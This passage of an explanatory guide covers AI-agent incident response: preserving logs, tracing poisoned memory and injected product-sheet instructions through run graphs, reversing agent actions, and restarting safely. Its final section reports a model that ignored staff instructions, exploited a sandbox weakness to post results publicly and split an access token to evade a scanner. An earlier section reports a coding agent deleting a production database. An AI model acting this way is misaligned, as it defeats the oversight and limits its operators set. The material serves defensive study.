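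The decision rule can still help, but both sides must count injuries. If a halt would do more harm than the failure, the threshold for rolling back alone falls below zero, so halting is the wrong first step at any value of p. A rollback is more attractive here because the sorting continues, provided the hospital has tested the old version and can check its decisions.

The balance changes if the agents can also take actions such as altering a prescription. The hospital should block that action immediately, let the agents continue sorting messages, and have staff take over prescriptions. CoSAI recommends assessing patient impact early in an incident, and its recovery plan includes switching to alternative systems. For a hospital, the alternative has to be ready before the agents go into service, with enough trained staff to run it at any hour.

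## Scoping the incident and restarting the agents

Once the harm has stopped, the retailer has to find out which customers and records the failure affected, reverse what it can, and decide when to restart the agents. All three steps depend on records that the clean-up can destroy.

### What to save before cleaning up

| What to save | Why engineers need it |
|---|---|
| The record of each run, with its version, prompts, settings and raw output | To list the affected runs and replay them |
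| The full text of every document the agent retrieved | To find runs that read the altered sheet, even if the supplier has since replaced it |
| Copies of the memory and the document index | To see which entries existed at a given time and which run wrote them |
| The history of the staged-rollout flag and other settings | To know which version served which customers, and when |
| Every tool call, with its arguments and the reply | To list the payments and messages that may need undoing |

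CoSAI also recommends giving each request an identifier that stays the same across services, so investigators can match a refund run to the payment provider's record of it. It suggests keeping the logs of outside components such as web servers and databases, which can fill gaps in the agent's own log.

Storage space is rarely a good reason to save less. If each run's record takes 200 kilobytes, 45,000 runs fill only 9 gigabytes. Automatic deletion is a bigger risk, so engineers should pause it as soon as they suspect an incident. They should also limit who can open the copies, which contain customers' messages and addresses.

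The saved text may contain a hidden instruction that still works. CoSAI warns that attackers can target the AI tools investigators use to analyse logs. A model that summarises the refund records should therefore run in isolation, without any tool that can pay, send or delete.

### Runs served by a faulty version

If version 42 was at fault, the scope starts with the runs it served. It served about 5% of 20,000 daily runs for two days, or roughly 2,000 runs. Engineers should take the list from the run records and use this estimate only as a check, because the flag assigns customers, and 5% of customers may make 4% or 7% of the requests. If the gap is larger, engineers should find out why. For example, another agent may have started version 42 without checking the flag.

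Most of the 2,000 decisions will be correct. If version 42 got 12% wrong, there are about 240 mistakes to find. At two minutes each, checking every decision would take staff 67 hours.

The list is complete only if version 42 left nothing behind for other runs to use. If it wrote to the shared memory, engineers also have to find the version 41 runs that read those entries, using the same method as for a hostile input.

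### Following a hostile input through the records

Version numbers don't show which runs were affected when the cause is a product sheet that both versions read. Suppose the altered sheet was in the store for 54 hours, during which the agents completed 45,000 runs. Reviewing every run would take 1,500 hours, and in most of them the agents never opened the sheet.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey, represent a run as a graph. Its nodes are pieces of information and steps in the run, and its links record how they are related. The retailer can manage with a simpler graph that has a link for each time a run read a stored item and another for each time a run wrote one. Engineers then walk through it from the altered sheet:

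1. They list the runs that read the sheet and find 225.
2. They list what those runs wrote and find that 18 of them added entries to memory.
3. They list the later runs that read any of those entries and find 640.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new runs until they find no more entries or runs.

In one possible path through the graph, a run reads the sheet on Tuesday morning and saves a note that lamps have a 300-day return period. On Wednesday, another run finds the note, pays a six-month-old claim and tells the customer that the policy allows it.

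If none of the 640 runs wrote to memory, the walk ends with 865 runs to review, or fewer if some runs read both the sheet and a bad entry. Reviewing all 865 would take 29 hours. About three quarters of these runs never opened the sheet, so a search for the sheet alone would have missed them. If the 640 wrote to memory as often as the first 225 did, engineers would also have to follow entries from another 51 runs. Dehghantanha describes self-replicating prompts that make an agent insert the same instructions into new sessions, which could extend the walk much further.

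Engineers should also look for effects other than refunds. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man tells investigators to ask whether anyone sent data outside the organisation, enabled a plug-in or broadened permissions. If one of the 225 runs gained a new permission, the scope should include everything agents did with that permission.

A run that read a bad entry didn't necessarily act on it. An agent may have read the sheet and declined the claim because the lamp was broken. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents *NeuroTaint*, a tool that tries to make this distinction by tracing whether content from a source influenced a later action, including through memory. On the paper's own benchmark of 400 scenarios, the tool found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. If the benchmark figure held and the retailer reviewed only the runs the tool flagged, it would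 miss six or seven of every 100 affected runs. It would be safer to check all 865 runs and use the tool to decide which to check first.

### Gaps in the logs

The walk fails wherever the log lacks a read or a write. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) explains how reads can be missing even when an operator logs every tool call. Some agents search their memory through a tool call, which appears in the log. In other systems, the surrounding software automatically inserts relevant memories into the model's input, so there is no tool call to record.

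Leong tried one kind of memory attack on both designs. The log recorded the memory read in all 80 successful attacks where the agent used a tool, but in none of the 141 where the software inserted the memory. Leong is the preprint's only author and has withdrawn the main practical claim of an earlier version, but this result follows almost directly from the two designs. The remedy is to log each retrieval as a separate event, which standard monitoring tools already support.

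Suppose one of the retailer's agents wrote the first bad entry six hours after the sheet arrived. Without a log of memory reads, any of the 40,000 runs in the next 48 hours could have used a bad entry. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which traces the inputs of tool calls backwards, treats a value as hostile if it can't identify the source. Under that rule, the retailer would have to review about 40,000 runs instead of 865.

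Engineers may be able to shorten the list by repeating only the memory search for each of those requests on saved copies of the memory. This takes much less computation than replaying whole runs, but it needs copies from roughly the right times. Engineers can also search for the known effect, such as refunds on lamps more than 30 days after purchase. That search would find the late claims quickly but miss anything else the hostile text made agents do.

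### Undoing completed actions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the party restoring it must be able to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. When an action doesn't meet them, the most the retailer can do is compensate for it with another action:

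| What the agent did | What the retailer can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a false return period to memory | Delete the entry | Decisions by runs that had already read it |
| Queued a wrong refund | Cancel it | A promise already made to the customer |
| Paid a wrong refund | Ask for the money back or accept the loss | Money the customer has spent |
| Declined a valid claim | Pay it late and apologise | The delay and lost trust |
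| Emailed a customer's address to an outsider | Tell the customer and help limit the damage | The outsider's knowledge of the address |

Actions that nobody can fully undo seem to be common. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 agent tools with AI help. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 in their least reversible class. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, again mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft, and most of the others moved the tool to a less reversible class.

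Restoring an old copy can also erase later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved file brought back its original text but erased edits that someone else had made since. A merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later edits when they were in separate paragraphs from the agent's, but it did not resolve overlapping edits. The retailer should likewise remove the bad memory entries individually if it can, to keep the good ones.

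Engineers generally reverse an agent's steps from last to first, since later steps often depend on earlier ones. If a refund agent approved a return and then queued the payment, staff would cancel the payment before reopening the return. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) reverses steps in this order from a log, without relying on a language model to work out what happened. SagaLLM, an earlier system reviewed in *POLAR* (2026), prepares a compensating action for each step in advance.

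*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends waiting for evidence from the payment service before retrying a payment that the halt interrupted. It also describes attacks in which restoring an agent to a saved point makes it repeat an action or regain authority it has already used. If the agent has already used a manager's approval for one large refund, restoring the run must not make that approval valid again.

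The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so that engineers who find a bad record have a limited list of actions to compensate for. Few systems seem ready for this, since only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

Sometimes a provider can recover data that looks permanently lost. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a car rental software company, along with its backups, in a single call to the hosting company Railway. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions by software took effect at once. A Railway employee told a user in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's forum, that such deletions were permanent. Railway nevertheless recovered PocketOS's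 data, and then extended the 48-hour window to deletions by software. An operator should therefore ask the provider before giving up on lost data, and check before an incident which of its agents' tools have such a window.

### AIR: repairs by the agent itself

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested software that makes an agent repair its own mistakes as they happen. Developers write rules in ordinary language. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers it, the condition that counts as an incident, and the repair. After every call to that tool, the agent checks the condition. If it holds, the agent carries out the repair with its own tools and abandons the task. The agent then writes a guardrail, a rule that blocks similar plans before the agent acts on them.

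In one example, an agent preparing a report copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. AIR has the agent delete the copy and check for others. The new guardrail blocks plans to copy files from system folders to users' folders.

Xiao and colleagues used GPT-5 agents on risky tasks in coding, a simulated home and a web browser. These are the totals across all the kinds of risk they tested:

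| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | New guardrail judged effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 that were repairable | 535 |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The coding agent's perfect repair rate excludes 445 incidents (78% of the total) of kinds that Xiao and colleagues considered irreversible, such as deleting files or posting them online. For those, AIR could only try to prevent a repeat.

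The team ran a sample of tasks three times, keeping the guardrails from earlier rounds, to measure how often incidents recurred. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 in 100 coding tasks, from 67 to 5 to 2 in 100 home tasks, and from 8 to 1 to 0 in 50 browser tasks. Each round used the same tasks, so this is good evidence that the agents stopped repeating known mistakes, but weaker evidence that they would avoid new ones. AIR flagged none of 85 safe tasks as incidents, but that test doesn't show how many harmless plans the new guardrails would block.

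Detailed repair instructions seem to help. The browser agent's success rate was 97.7% with them and 76.6% without them. The 97.7% appears to count only detected incidents. Across all 47 incidents, 43 repairs would be a 91% success rate. The checks made safe tasks take about 40% longer.

These conditions were favourable because the developers wrote the rules from the datasets' own descriptions of the risks. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection was 85% for coding, 96% for the home and 89% for the browser.

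AIR could help the refund agents with mistakes the retailer can describe in advance, such as paying a refund after the return period. It would probably miss the altered product sheet if the agent used that sheet to check its decision. An agent obeying a hidden instruction may also judge its own behaviour poorly. One of the paper's sample repairs deletes a phishing email, which an investigator would want to keep, so the retailer's rules should quarantine suspect items instead.

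### Conditions for restarting

What the retailer has to do before restarting depends on the cause:

| Cause | What has to happen first | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A deployed change | Engineers replace the version and remove its bad memory entries | Replays of the failed runs, then a small share of live requests |
| A supplier change | The supplier reverses it, or the retailer moves to another model or host | The same replays on the service the agents will use |
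| Poisoned data | Engineers purge the bad entry, its copies and anything agents derived from it | Replays on the cleaned stores, and a search for remaining copies |
| Injected instructions | Engineers block the source, purge copies and replace exposed credentials | Replays of the saved text and variants of it |
| No cause found | The retailer withdraws the harmful action or requires approval for it | The agents' decisions, with staff checking them before any payment |

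After a faulty change, a run of clean results is useful evidence. Suppose the corrected version handles 3,000 requests without the failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

Engineers should count only the failure they are investigating, because the refund agents normally get 1% of decisions wrong for other reasons. A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 20 failures a day, and engineers would need 30,000 runs without that failure to lower the upper limit on its rate to 0.01%.

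The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. On that assumption, Leong's 0 in 141 trials gives an upper limit of 2.65%, using a slightly different formula. But the trials came from only nine groups of similar scenarios, and counting groups instead of trials raises the limit to 29.9%. Likewise, if the 3,000 requests all concern a few products, the retailer can be much less sure that the rate is below 0.1%.

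After a hostile input, 3,000 clean runs are weak evidence of safety, even if they are independent. Agents no longer read the sheet once engineers have removed it, so the runs don't show what would happen if someone planted another. An attacker also chooses the wording and timing, so ordinary requests are a poor sample of what they might send next.

The retailer therefore has to replay the saved inputs with the hostile text still in them, using simulated tools. It should add variants that reword the instruction, move it to another document or place it in memory. Replaying a variant 59 times gives a 95% chance of catching it if it works 5% of the time, so testing 20 variants takes 1,180 replays. A determined attacker can try many more than 20 variants, so passing these tests doesn't justify removing the limits on what agents may pay without approval.

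These replays don't show whether the live stores are clean. After the purge, engineers have to search for close copies that the graph walk may have missed. They also need to clear cached answers and open sessions.

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with criteria and approvals for each phase and closer monitoring than usual. The refund agents' backlog is a good reason to go slowly. A four-hour halt leaves about 3,300 requests waiting. Staff may already have paid some of them by hand, and others may contain the text that caused the failure. Before increasing the rate, the retailer could release a few hundred requests, check them against the payment records, and have staff approve each refund.

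### OpenAI's restart of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a real restart. The company had given some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During this monitored use, the model did things that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't covered.

In one case, the model was working on a public speed contest for training language models, and staff told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access, then posted the results publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised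 pieces and reassembled them later.

OpenAI paused internal access and quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen the idea in it, and six successive record-setting entries cited the submission.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks each session as a whole, because each step can seem acceptable even when the overall plan is not. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it. The company then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model through them again with these safeguards.

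OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. It didn't give the number of replays or the share of bad actions caught. It acknowledges that the model might not try the same thing each time, partly because the recreated environments were imperfect, so some of the apparent improvement could be luck.

The severity ratings are also questionable. One case rated low-severity was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which did no harm only because it timed out. When deciding whether to restart the agents, the retailer should rate such an action by the harm it would have done if it had succeeded.

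OpenAI restored only limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. That result is encouraging, but it covers a small group of users and one model. OpenAI still had to pause tool use much more widely in September, although the run that triggered that pause may not have had the same safeguards.

OpenAI also resumed work gradually after another pause in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it restored a more restricted way for models to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. Many workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments, and OpenAI prioritized moving its safety and alignment work.
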